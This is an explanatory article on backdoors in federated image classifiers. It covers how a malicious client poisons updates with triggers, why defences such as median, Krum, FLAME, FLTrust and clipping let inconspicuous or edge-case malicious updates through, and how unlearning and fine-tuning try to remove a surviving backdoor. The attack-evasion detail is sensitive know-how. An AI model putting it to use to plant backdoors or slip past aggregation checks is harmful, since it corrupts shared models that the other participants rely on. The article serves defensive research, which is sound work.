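# Removing backdoors from trained federated models by unlearning

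## What is a backdoor in a federated model, and what counts as removing it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one global model. Google has used federated learning to improve next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, 2026). Because the data never leaves the clients, the server has to accept copies without being able to inspect what they were trained on. A malicious client can use this to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input but leaves its ordinary behaviour intact.

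Many defences try to keep backdoors out during training, but part of the backdoor often survives. In machine unlearning, the server tries to remove the backdoor from the finished model without retraining it from scratch. Whether that succeeds depends a good deal on what counts as "removed", and researchers have used the word for quite different results.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. FedAvg is still the most widely adopted optimisation algorithm in federated learning, according to *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026).

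1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model for a few passes over its own data.
3. Each client sends its new version of the model back. The data stays where it is.
4. The server averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more data.

If $w_t$ stands for the global model's parameters at round $t$, $S_t$ for the chosen clients, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the version it returns, the new global model is

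$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The server repeats this until further rounds barely improve the model, which is then called the converged model. McMahan and colleagues designed the method for non-IID data, meaning that clients' datasets differ in their mix of classes or features. For example, the photographs on one person's phone are not a representative sample of everyone's. Honest clients therefore return different versions of the model, which makes a dishonest client harder to spot.

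Suppose three clients train a model to read traffic signs. Clients A and B hold 400 images each, and client C, which is malicious, holds 200. Some of C's images have a small yellow square in the bottom-right corner and the false label "speed limit", as in an illustration of this kind of attack in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025). The rest of C's images are ordinary. Real networks have millions of weights, but this example uses only two. Weight $u$ links the shape of a stop sign to the answer "stop", and weight $v$ links the yellow square to the answer "speed limit". At the start of the round, $u$ is 0.8 and $v$ is 0.

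| | Images | Share in the average | $u$ after training | $v$ after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client A | 400 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Client B | 400 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Client C (malicious) | 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Combined model | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A and B have no images with yellow squares, so their data doesn't change $v$. C also has ordinary images, and learns about stop signs from them just as A and B do. The averaged $u$ is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.0, and the averaged $v$ is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. The combined model is now better at its intended task, but it also weakly associates yellow squares with speed limits. Averaging reduced C's effect on $v$ to a fifth without cancelling it, and C can increase $v$ again the next time the server picks it.

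C's $u$ is the most typical of the three. Its $v$ stands out in this toy example, but a real backdoor is spread over many unlabelled weights, most of which the model also uses on normal inputs.

### The attacker's two goals

The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. An input without the trigger is a clean input. The square is a pixel-pattern trigger, which someone must add to the input. A trigger can also be a feature of the scene itself, so that nobody has to alter the image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the paper that opened this subject, concentrates on backdoors with this second kind of trigger and calls them semantic backdoors. One of its examples is an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

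Whatever the trigger, the attacker wants two things of the same model: normal answers on clean inputs and the target label on triggered ones. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, a clean-up method that later sections examine closely, write the malicious client's training problem as

$$\min_{W}\; \mathcal{L}(W; D^{\text{clean}}) + \lambda_a\, \mathcal{L}(W; D^{\text{trigger}}),$$

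where $W$ is the client's version of the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are) and the two datasets are the client's ordinary and poisoned examples. "Wrong" on the poisoned examples means failing to give the target label. The factor $\lambda_a$ sets how hard the client pushes the backdoor. A high value plants it more firmly but may make the update easier to detect. The clean term is there for the attacker's own protection, since a model that read ordinary signs badly would fail the first routine check. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a requirement about time: the backdoor should still work several rounds after the attacker's last contribution.

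Each goal has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs assigned to the target label}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}} .$$

The triggered test set should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, with ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, because it would correctly classify speed-limit signs with a yellow square on them.

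### Three ways to arrange triggers

The experiments on SCRUB-FL use three arrangements of triggers and target labels, which are not equally easy to test for. In a One-to-One attack, a single trigger leads to a single target label, as in the traffic-sign example. A One-to-N attack uses several variants of one trigger, each with its own target label. For example, a yellow square might lead to "speed limit" and a blue one to "no entry". In an N-to-One attack, several triggers must all appear in the input before the model gives the target label. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) also distinguishes triggers that work independently from triggers that work only in combination.

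The difference matters to a defender who has found one suspicious patch. Under One-to-N, removing the model's response to that patch leaves the other variants working. Under N-to-One, the defender can stamp the patch on a thousand test images, get normal predictions for all of them and wrongly conclude that the model has no backdoor. An ASR for an N-to-One attack is meaningful only if every test image carries the full set of triggers.

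### Retraining as the benchmark

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen data or a chosen behaviour, without full retraining. The field grew largely out of privacy law, particularly the right to have personal data erased, and took its idea of success from there. If a company must erase a customer's records, the ideal result is the model it would have had without them. Ng and colleagues call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold" standard. They distinguish exact unlearning, which produces a model provably equivalent to a retrained one, from approximate unlearning, which produces a model close to it with less computation. In *SoK*, a survey of federated unlearning, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) write the aim as $w_{un} \simeq w_{re}$, meaning that the unlearned model should perform as much like the retrained one as possible.

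For a backdoor the appeal is obvious. Train the traffic-sign model again without client C, and $v$ never moves from 0.

The server can rarely do this. It has no data to retrain on, so it would have to call the honest clients back for another full course of rounds, and some of them will have left the federation. It would also have to know that C was the culprit. Identifying only some of the bad data may not be enough. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for non-federated image classifiers. Retraining did not remove the harm even when they had identified and deleted 80% of the manipulated examples, which would leave 100 in a training set of 50,000 images. By the same logic, if a server expels three of four attackers and retrains, the fourth may well plant the backdoor again.

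In that situation retraining is no longer the gold standard, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also says, and another method can give a better result. Goel and colleagues found that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a patch backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. However, it noticeably lowered overall accuracy and failed completely on a manipulation that swapped labels between two classes.

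Federated unlearning methods take two main approaches to removing backdoors. Contribution unlearning tries to cancel what identified clients added to the model, so the natural comparison is still a model retrained without those clients. Trigger unlearning trains the model to stop linking a known or estimated trigger to the target label. Because this approach aims to change the model's behaviour, researchers have to specify which behaviour would count as removing the backdoor.

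### Four standards for removal

Nearly every study reports a low ASR as the standard for removal. The ASR need not reach zero, because even a model that was never attacked will misclassify some triggered inputs as the target label. The sensible comparison is the ASR of a clean model on the same test images.

Removing a backdoor must also preserve clean accuracy, because a server can lower any attack success rate (ASR) by ruining the model. Wehbi and colleagues require the cleaned model to perform within a small tolerance of one trained with no malicious clients, which is stricter than comparing it with the backdoored model.

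Neither number settles whether the model now gives correct answers on triggered inputs. Take a classifier with ten classes and 1,000 triggered test images, none of them from the target class, and suppose two clean-up methods each cut the ASR from 98% to 4%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Target label | Correct class | Some other wrong class | ASR | Correct on triggered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
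| Before clean-up | 980 | 15 | 5 | 98% | 1.5% |
| After method X | 40 | 107 | 853 | 4% | 10.7% |
| After method Y | 40 | 900 | 60 | 4% | 90% |

Method X broke the link between the trigger and the target label without restoring the correct label. The model spreads the remaining 960 images evenly across the nine other classes, about 107 to each, and only one of those classes is correct. Both methods have the same ASR and could have the same clean accuracy. But after method X, an attacker with a yellow sticker can still usually make the model misread a stop sign, even though they can no longer reliably make it read the sign as a speed limit.

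*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, calls the share in the last column robust accuracy and notes that the sum of this share and the ASR cannot exceed 1. Robust accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees an ASR of at most 10%, but the ASR can be low even when few answers are correct. Goel and colleagues call the same quantity corrected accuracy and make it the main goal of unlearning manipulated data. They contrast this with privacy-focused methods, some of which push the model towards equal probabilities for every class on the data it is to forget.

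SCRUB-FL also trains the model towards equal probabilities on inputs that resemble triggered ones. Its formal goal is to keep triggered inputs from receiving the target label while maintaining clean accuracy, which gives no reason to prefer method Y over method X. Equal probabilities may be good enough in a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, but in a system that must act on its best guess, they leave the attacker with a way to cause errors.

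The last standard is that no trace of the backdoor remains that someone could easily revive. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that models with an ASR near zero after clean-up could still hold the original backdoor, dormant, in their hidden-layer activations. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026), on federated unlearning, observes that a fall in backdoor success confirms that the model has unlearned the pattern but cannot prove that the associated features are gone. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) concludes that nobody should treat ASR as a direct proxy for risk. Good behaviour on test inputs, even triggered ones, cannot by itself show that a model meets this standard, so someone has to inspect the model's internals or try to reactivate the backdoor.

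### What the server has to work with after training

When training ends, the server holds the converged model and can run any input through it. Jeong and colleagues describe a server that also has every update the clients sent, but no raw data. This is possible only if the server stored the updates. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store them once the server had applied them, and thought they should be ephemeral to protect privacy. Some systems go further and use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that this also prevents the server from tracing a suspicious update to its sender.

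The server does not know the trigger, the target label or which clients were malicious, and it may not know that there was an attack. In many clean-up methods, the server has a reference set, a small collection of clean inputs that it uses to keep or restore ordinary performance. In the SCRUB-FL experiments, this set contains 500 labelled images.

With such a set, the server can estimate clean accuracy. It cannot compute either the ASR or the share of correct answers on triggered inputs, because both require the trigger. Researchers can report these figures because they planted the backdoors themselves. In the field, the server's operator would have to decide whether the model was clean without either figure.

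## Why do malicious updates get past defences at aggregation?

If a server can't easily tell whether a finished model is clean, it can try to keep the backdoor out when it combines the clients' models each round. An aggregation-time defence is a rule that filters, weights, clips or adds noise to what the clients send at this step. Most of these rules work on updates, where client $i$'s update is the model it returned minus the model it received, $u_i = w_{t+1}^i - w_t$.

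Every rule depends on some expectation about what honest updates look like. Malicious updates get through where that expectation is wrong.

### How the main defences work

The simplest change is for the server to take the coordinate-wise median, which is the middle value of each weight across clients, instead of the average. In the traffic-sign example, the three clients returned 0, 0 and 1.0 for $v$, the weight that links the yellow square to "speed limit". Averaging gave 0.2, but the median is 0, so the backdoor disappears. The server can also use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest.

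Krum, a rule from 2017, judges whole updates. Each update gets a score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-m-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, $n$ is the number of updates and $m$ is the number of malicious clients the rule has to withstand. The server keeps the single update with the lowest score and discards the others. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. These rules all need honest clients to be in the majority and their updates to lie close together. Krum needs slightly more than a majority: Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, give its condition as $2m + 2 < n$, which allows at most 8 malicious clients among 20.

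Norm clipping limits the length of an update and leaves its direction alone. With a limit $\eta$, the server replaces each update by

$$u_i' = u_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right).$$

Clipping limits the size of each update to $\eta$, so an attacker who multiplies an update by 50 to dominate the average gains nothing beyond that limit. The server can then add random noise to mask what remains of the backdoor. This method borrows from differential privacy, which hides any one person's contribution to a result, but it usually adds too little noise to guarantee privacy. With clipping and noise, the server doesn't have to decide who is honest, but it needs a limit loose enough for honest learning and tight enough to stop a backdoor, and noise that harms the backdoor more than the ordinary task.

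Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined filtering, clipping and noise. In each round, the server does the following.

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of returned models. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero for two models that point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.
2. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which groups models that lie close together. A cluster must contain at least $n/2 + 1$ models, so there can be only one. The server discards every model outside it.
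3. It finds the median length of the updates and shortens any longer update to that length.
4. It averages the remaining models and adds Gaussian noise to the result.

FLAME's filtering and clipping reduce how much noise the last step must add, which protects accuracy on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues assume that attackers control fewer than half the clients. They wanted FLAME to work without assumptions about how data are distributed, but its clustering step still relies on most honest models falling into one cluster.

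FLTrust gives the server something other than the clients to compare with. In this method, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced, the server collects a small clean dataset of its own and trains on it in each round to produce a trusted update $u_0$. It then scores each client by how well the client's update agrees in direction with its own, and combines the updates in proportion to their scores:

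$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\bigr), \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i .$$

The fraction $\lVert u_0 \rVert / \lVert u_i \rVert$ rescales every update to the length of the server's own. An update at a right angle to $u_0$, or pointing away from it, gets zero weight. The method doesn't need an honest majority, and *FLTrust* (2020) reports that models trained under attack by a large fraction of malicious clients were as good as FedAvg models trained with no attack. It does need honest updates to point roughly the same way as the server's. An honest client with unusual data and a cosine of 0.1 gets a sixth of the weight of a client at 0.6. A malicious client that also learns the ordinary task can score well, because the score reflects the direction of the whole update. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that keeping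 clean data on the server conflicts with the privacy purpose of federated learning and is often impractical.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Suppose the traffic-sign model has a third weight, $r$, which starts at 0 and links a snow-covered triangle to "give way". Only client B, in the mountains, has images of snow-covered signs, so the three clients return 0, 1.0 and 0. The median is again 0. Taking the median removed the backdoor, but here it removes everything the model would have learned about snow-covered signs. An honest client with rare data produces the same pattern of numbers as an attacker with a yellow square.

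Attackers can also shift the aggregate further when honest clients' updates differ more. In an invented example, five honest clients return −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for some weight, and two malicious clients return 0.4. The median moves from 0 to 0.01. If the honest values are instead −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the same two malicious values move the median to 0.2, and neither is the largest value in the list. Such shifts matter more when they happen in many weights at once. Median-of-means averages updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Fenaux and colleagues found that under this rule, minor changes in individual weights added up to a large movement in the attacker's direction.

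Fang and Chen (2023) argue in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* that robust aggregation rules usually assume clients have similar data, which is rarely true in federated learning. They add that a server usually has to apply these rules more strictly to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) much, and that strict rules can seriously slow normal training.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) show in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* how much an attack's success depends on the way data is divided among clients. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, of whom 10 were malicious. The server drew 10 clients per round, so each draw contained one attacker on average. A lower value of the parameter $\alpha$ means that the classes are divided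 less evenly among clients. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Evenly mixed data | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 97.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.8 | 30.2 | 61.3 | 98.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.3 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 97.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.6 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 97.9 |
| FLAME | 10.9 | 87.2 | 93.8 | 98.9 |
| Clipping and noise | 84.5 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 89.4 |
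| Krum | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Most of the defences that worked on evenly mixed data failed at $\alpha = 0.1$. Krum always kept the backdoor out, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 39.1% because it learns from only one client per round. With no attack and no defence, the model reached 74.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Yang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and another team might have tuned FLAME better. Uneven data also don't always help the attacker. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues with 20 clients, two malicious clients could defeat FLAME on evenly mixed data, but four were needed on uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$). Another filter, Multi-Metrics, was harder to defeat on evenly mixed data, where the attack needed four malicious clients instead of two.

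### Backdoors that look ordinary

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, point out that the usual measures, such as length and cosine similarity, are often similar for malicious and honest updates, because a malicious client also learns the ordinary task. Some weights may serve both that task and the backdoor. The differences shrink further as the model approaches convergence, so filters based on these measures become less effective late in training.

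An attacker can also choose how much a malicious model stands out. Nguyen and colleagues describe malicious models that point in an unusual direction, ones that are unusually long, and ones kept close to honest models in both direction and length. They concede that no one can guarantee detecting every malicious model, since the attacker controls both properties. FLAME's filter is meant to remove the models that would do the most damage, and clipping and noise are meant to deal with the rest.

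Keeping an update inconspicuous usually weakens the backdoor it carries. But a weak effect in each round may be enough for the attacker if small contributions can accumulate.

A filter can help the attacker. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30%, or 6 out of 20. A malicious update among those six makes up a sixth of an equally weighted average, instead of a twentieth without the filter. Hu and colleagues found a case in which Multi-Krum did worse than no defence. For an attack that penalises distance from the previous global model, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 13.88% with plain FedAvg. With Multi-Krum, it was 26.76% in their results table but 46.76% in their text. They attribute the increase to Multi-Krum selecting the wrong updates.

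### What the server sees in a single round

Many guarantees assume an honest majority, but the majority that counts is the one in the current round. Take a federation of 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, from which the server draws 20 at random. Honest clients outnumber attackers by three to two overall. If $X$ is the number of malicious clients in the draw, the chance that they outnumber the honest ones is

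$$P(X \geq 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{20} \frac{\binom{40}{k}\binom{60}{20-k}}{\binom{100}{20}} \approx 0.1017 .$$

By simple arithmetic, attackers outnumber honest clients in about one round in ten. In another 11.9% of rounds, there are ten of each. Krum has a stricter condition, which allows at most 8 attackers among 20 clients, and more than 8 are drawn in 39.6% of rounds.

The risk falls quickly as the share of attackers falls. The figures in this table are calculated by treating each round as an independent random draw.

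| Malicious clients among 100 | Chance of a malicious majority in a draw of 20 | Chance of at least one such round in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 0.85% | 57% |
| 40 | 10.2% | over 99.9% |

When most of the models in a round are malicious, a majority-based rule can keep them and reject the honest ones. FLAME, for example, needs a cluster of 11 among 20 models. Eleven attackers who send similar models can form that cluster by themselves, and the server then discards all nine honest models. Yang and colleagues saw defences fail in this way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 50%, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.75% to 95.38% under Krum and from 2.33% to 100% under FLAME.

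All these filters also need to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Some defences partly avoid this problem. Fenaux and colleagues note that clipping is attractive in such systems because clients can prove cryptographically that their updates respect a length limit without revealing them. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that several parties compute jointly on hidden updates. But a server that runs ordinary secure aggregation cannot filter updates.

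### Can you really backdoor federated learning?

Clipping and a little noise no longer seem to be enough, but *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) argued that they would be. In its experiments with handwritten characters, an attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients and the complexity of the backdoor task. Clipping and weak noise made the attacks tested less effective without hurting overall performance.

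Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied a year later in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). Their answer was partly theoretical. They showed that, in the general case, a model that is robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. Guaranteeing robustness to backdoors would therefore also solve the major open problem of robustness to adversarial examples.

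They also proved that checking whether a network contains a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. They further proved that a backdoor can occupy such a tiny part of the input space that a search guided by the model's gradients is very unlikely to find it. These worst-case results rule out a universal guarantee, but a server may still be able to detect a trigger such as a yellow square in the corner of an image.

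The practical half of the paper introduced edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker mislabels genuine but rare inputs, like the signs in snow. Hardly any honest client has such examples, so the honest updates do little to counteract the false label.

More recent experiments by Hu and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the two positions. They tested clipping and noise on handwritten digits against three attacks. The defence cut the ASR of the crudest attack, which greatly enlarges the malicious update, from 95.67% to 9.21% and kept clean accuracy at 98.68%, much as Sun and colleagues would have predicted. The second attack penalises distance from the previous global model, and its ASR fell only from 53.23% to 51.45%. The third, an edge-case attack, also keeps the malicious model close to the global one, which leaves the server little excess length to clip. Its ASR fell only from 88.37%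 to 85.02%. On CIFAR-10 the defence cut the edge-case attack's ASR from 63.65% to 15.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.17% to 72.11%.

### The gap between filtering and removal

Fenaux and colleagues offer a theory of why single defences fail. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average update expected from malicious clients and the average expected from honest ones:

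$$\delta = \bigl\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{malicious}}] \,\bigr\rVert_2 .$$

Fenaux and colleagues call filtering and robust aggregation the anvil. These defences work well when $\delta$ is large, since an update far from the others is easy to spot or limit, and they stop the backdoor above some value $\delta_1$. The hammer is removal, such as briefly retraining the combined model on clean data. It works well when $\delta$ is small, because retraining can remove a weakly planted backdoor before doing much harm to the ordinary task, and it succeeds below some value $\delta_2$. A server that uses both is exposed only to attacks between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that $\delta_2 \geq \delta_1$ for the right pair of defences, which would close the gap.

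Adding more defences doesn't always help, because they may guard against the same kind of update. FLAME has three components, but two of them, clustering and clipping, both deal with large deviations. Some researchers think it remains open to attacks in which a larger number of clients each send an update that deviates only slightly.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and a deliberately extreme attacker, who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned the combined model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, capping the size of each training step. They set the threshold for a successful attack at an ASR of 50%. The middle columns show the fewest malicious clients that defeated each defence without fine-tuning. The last two columns show the results when fine-tuning followed the defence.

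| Defence | Clients needed, alone | ASR, alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | ASR, with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% | – | – |

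Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations undefeated because even 8 malicious clients could not push the ASR past 50%. That standard is generous, since the trigger still worked on more than a third of test images with Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning. The combination with FLAME did better, but its clean accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model facing 8 attackers.

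The combinations worked much better against ordinary attacks from earlier papers. The ASR was between 3% and 4% in all but one of those tests. In the exception, an attack that enlarges the malicious update reached 21.7% against Krum with fine-tuning.

The evidence that existing defences fail is also narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences, including their own fine-tuning method, and write that these attacks break them, but they ran experiments on only seven because they expected similar results from the other six. The evidence for the conjecture depends on their attacks being the best available, and a better one might still find a gap. Even so, the results are a practical reason to add a removal step at the server, because three defences that one to four attackers could defeat withstood eight after fine-tuning was added.

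### Defences with better results

Several recent defences look for signs of a backdoor other than an update's distance from its neighbours. Xu and colleagues proposed MASA, which uses machine unlearning to detect malicious clients. The server adjusts the weights of each client's model to make its answers worse on a small reference set of clean images. Weights that serve only the backdoor have little effect on clean images, so the adjustments fall on the other weights, and the loss of a malicious client's model rises faster than that of an honest client's.

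Before doing this, the server mixes some of the average update $\bar{u}$ into each model to even out differences in client data. The mixed model is

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_t + \lambda u_i + (1-\lambda)\bar{u},$$

and Xu and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ between just above 0.5 and 1.0. In their tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data, 0.7 gave a good balance between keeping honest updates and rejecting malicious ones. The server adds up the loss $A_i$ that each model produces during unlearning, subtracts the median loss of all the models and divides by the standard deviation. It rejects any client whose score reaches a threshold, normally 1.0.

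With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, MASA had an average attack success rate of 0.88% across three attacks, compared with 99.98% for FedAvg. Its model classified 88.7% of triggered images correctly, close to the 89.0% that a filter removing exactly the malicious updates would have given. The result on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is more impressive. At $\alpha = 0.1$, against a simple patch backdoor, MASA's model classified 50.0% of triggered images correctly, compared with 0.42% for Multi-Krum's.

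A stricter threshold blocks more malicious updates but also rejects more honest ones. On uneven data, the normal setting accepted 98.5% of honest updates and 6.8% of malicious ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the share of malicious updates accepted to 4.5%, but the server then rejected about one honest update in nine. Raising it to 1.5 let through 71.7% of malicious updates.

MASA depends heavily on its reference set. With 500 clean images and uneven data, the attack success rate was 0.77%, but it rose to 60.37% with 100 images and 99.99% with 50. Xu and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know which defence the server uses. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack for better-informed attackers, but did not test it against MASA.

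In one test by Xu and colleagues, with 100 clients and 20 drawn at random each round, MASA held the average attack success rate (ASR) to 1.21%. They say that malicious clients could form a majority of those drawn. If they kept their usual 20% share of attackers, though, this works out to about one round in 12,500, and their CIFAR-10 training lasted 100 rounds. The result is therefore little evidence of how MASA would perform in a federation where 40% of clients are malicious.

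FAROS, from Hu and colleagues, tries to make faint differences easier to see. After normalising the updates, the server raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi_t$ and keeps its sign. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger goes from three times the smaller to nine times. The power varies from round to round:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-\kappa D_t},$$

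where $D_t$ measures how widely the updates' directions vary and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the power falls as that variation grows. When the updates are close together, which may mean that an attacker is hiding among them, the server magnifies strongly. When they are already spread out, it magnifies less, to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. It then finds a core group of updates that agree most with the rest, computes the group's centre and keeps the updates nearest to it.

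With 200 clients, 20 sampled per round and moderately uneven data, three attacks on CIFAR-10 had success rates of 0.52%, 3.43% and 2.67% against FAROS. Against Scope, the earlier defence on which FAROS builds, they had success rates of 1.62%, 4.56% and 5.12%. These improvements are small, and the paper is inconsistent about the third FAROS result, which its text gives as 4.67%. Hu and colleagues also assume that most of the clients drawn in each round are honest, which random sampling can't guarantee when there are many attackers.

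Yang and colleagues' own method avoids both the reference set and the need for a majority. They published a later version as *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), but the figures here come from the 2023 preprint. After provisionally combining all the updates, the server trains an image generator to produce, for each class, a picture that the new global model confidently assigns to that class and the previous one does not. Each picture shows something the model has just learned, which could be a trigger or an ordinary feature of the class. A second generator therefore looks for patterns that, when laid over other pictures, make the model assign them to the class, as a trigger would. The server then tests each client's model on these patterns, rejects any model that assigns one to its corresponding class with high confidence, and combines the rest.

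On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the older rules had ASRs above 97%, while this method had an ASR of 7.4%. An unattacked model had 6.5%, so there was almost nothing left to remove. On MNIST, the ASR was 0.85% even when 80% of clients were malicious, though clean accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 93.8% because so few honest clients remained. When Yang and colleagues left out the second generator in a test on German traffic signs at $\alpha = 0.1$, the ASR rose from 0.48% to 89.69%.

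A weakness of the method is that its first step assumes the previous global model is clean. The generator searches only for what the model has learned since the last round. If a backdoor has already entered the model unnoticed, both the old and new versions will respond to the trigger, and comparing them will no longer single out the trigger.

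## Why does the backdoor stay in the converged model?

A defence can weaken every malicious update and still leave a working backdoor, because attackers may take part in many rounds and their small contributions add up. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a new filter, reports that the defences it compared against left enough malicious influence for the backdoor to persist. How much these contributions build up depends on how much of the backdoor honest training removes in the meantime.

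### How small contributions add up

Suppose that in the traffic-sign example, clipping prevents client C from changing $v$, the weight behind the yellow-square backdoor, by more than 0.1 per round. C's update counts for a fifth of the average, so C adds 0.02 to $v$ per round instead of the 0.2 it added without a defence. If the trigger works once $v$ reaches 0.5 and nothing reduces $v$, C's backdoor works after 25 rounds.

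In a real network, $v$ would stand for the model's position along a trigger direction, meaning the combination of weight changes that strengthens the response to the trigger. Let $a$ be the amount the attackers add in each round and $r$ the fraction of $v$ that honest training removes. Then

$$v_{t+1} = (1-r)\,v_t + a .$$

The value settles when the amount removed, $r v$, equals the amount added. The steady level is therefore

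$$v^* = \frac{a}{r}, \qquad \text{and, starting from zero,} \qquad v_t = \frac{a}{r}\bigl(1-(1-r)^t\bigr).$$

After the attackers leave, $a$ is zero and $v$ shrinks by the fraction $r$ each round. The last column of this table assumes they stayed until $v$ had settled.

| Added per round | Removed per round | Steady level | Rounds until the trigger works | Rounds until it fails after the attack |
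| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.1 | never | – |
| 0.02 | 1% | 2.0 | 29 | 138 |
| 0.002 | 1% | 0.2 | never | – |

Weakening the attack tenfold is enough to stop the backdoor when honest training removes 20% of the backdoor per round, but if honest training removes only 1%, the same defence leaves $v$ at four times the level at which the trigger works. To keep the backdoor out, the server has to hold $a$ below $0.5r$, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

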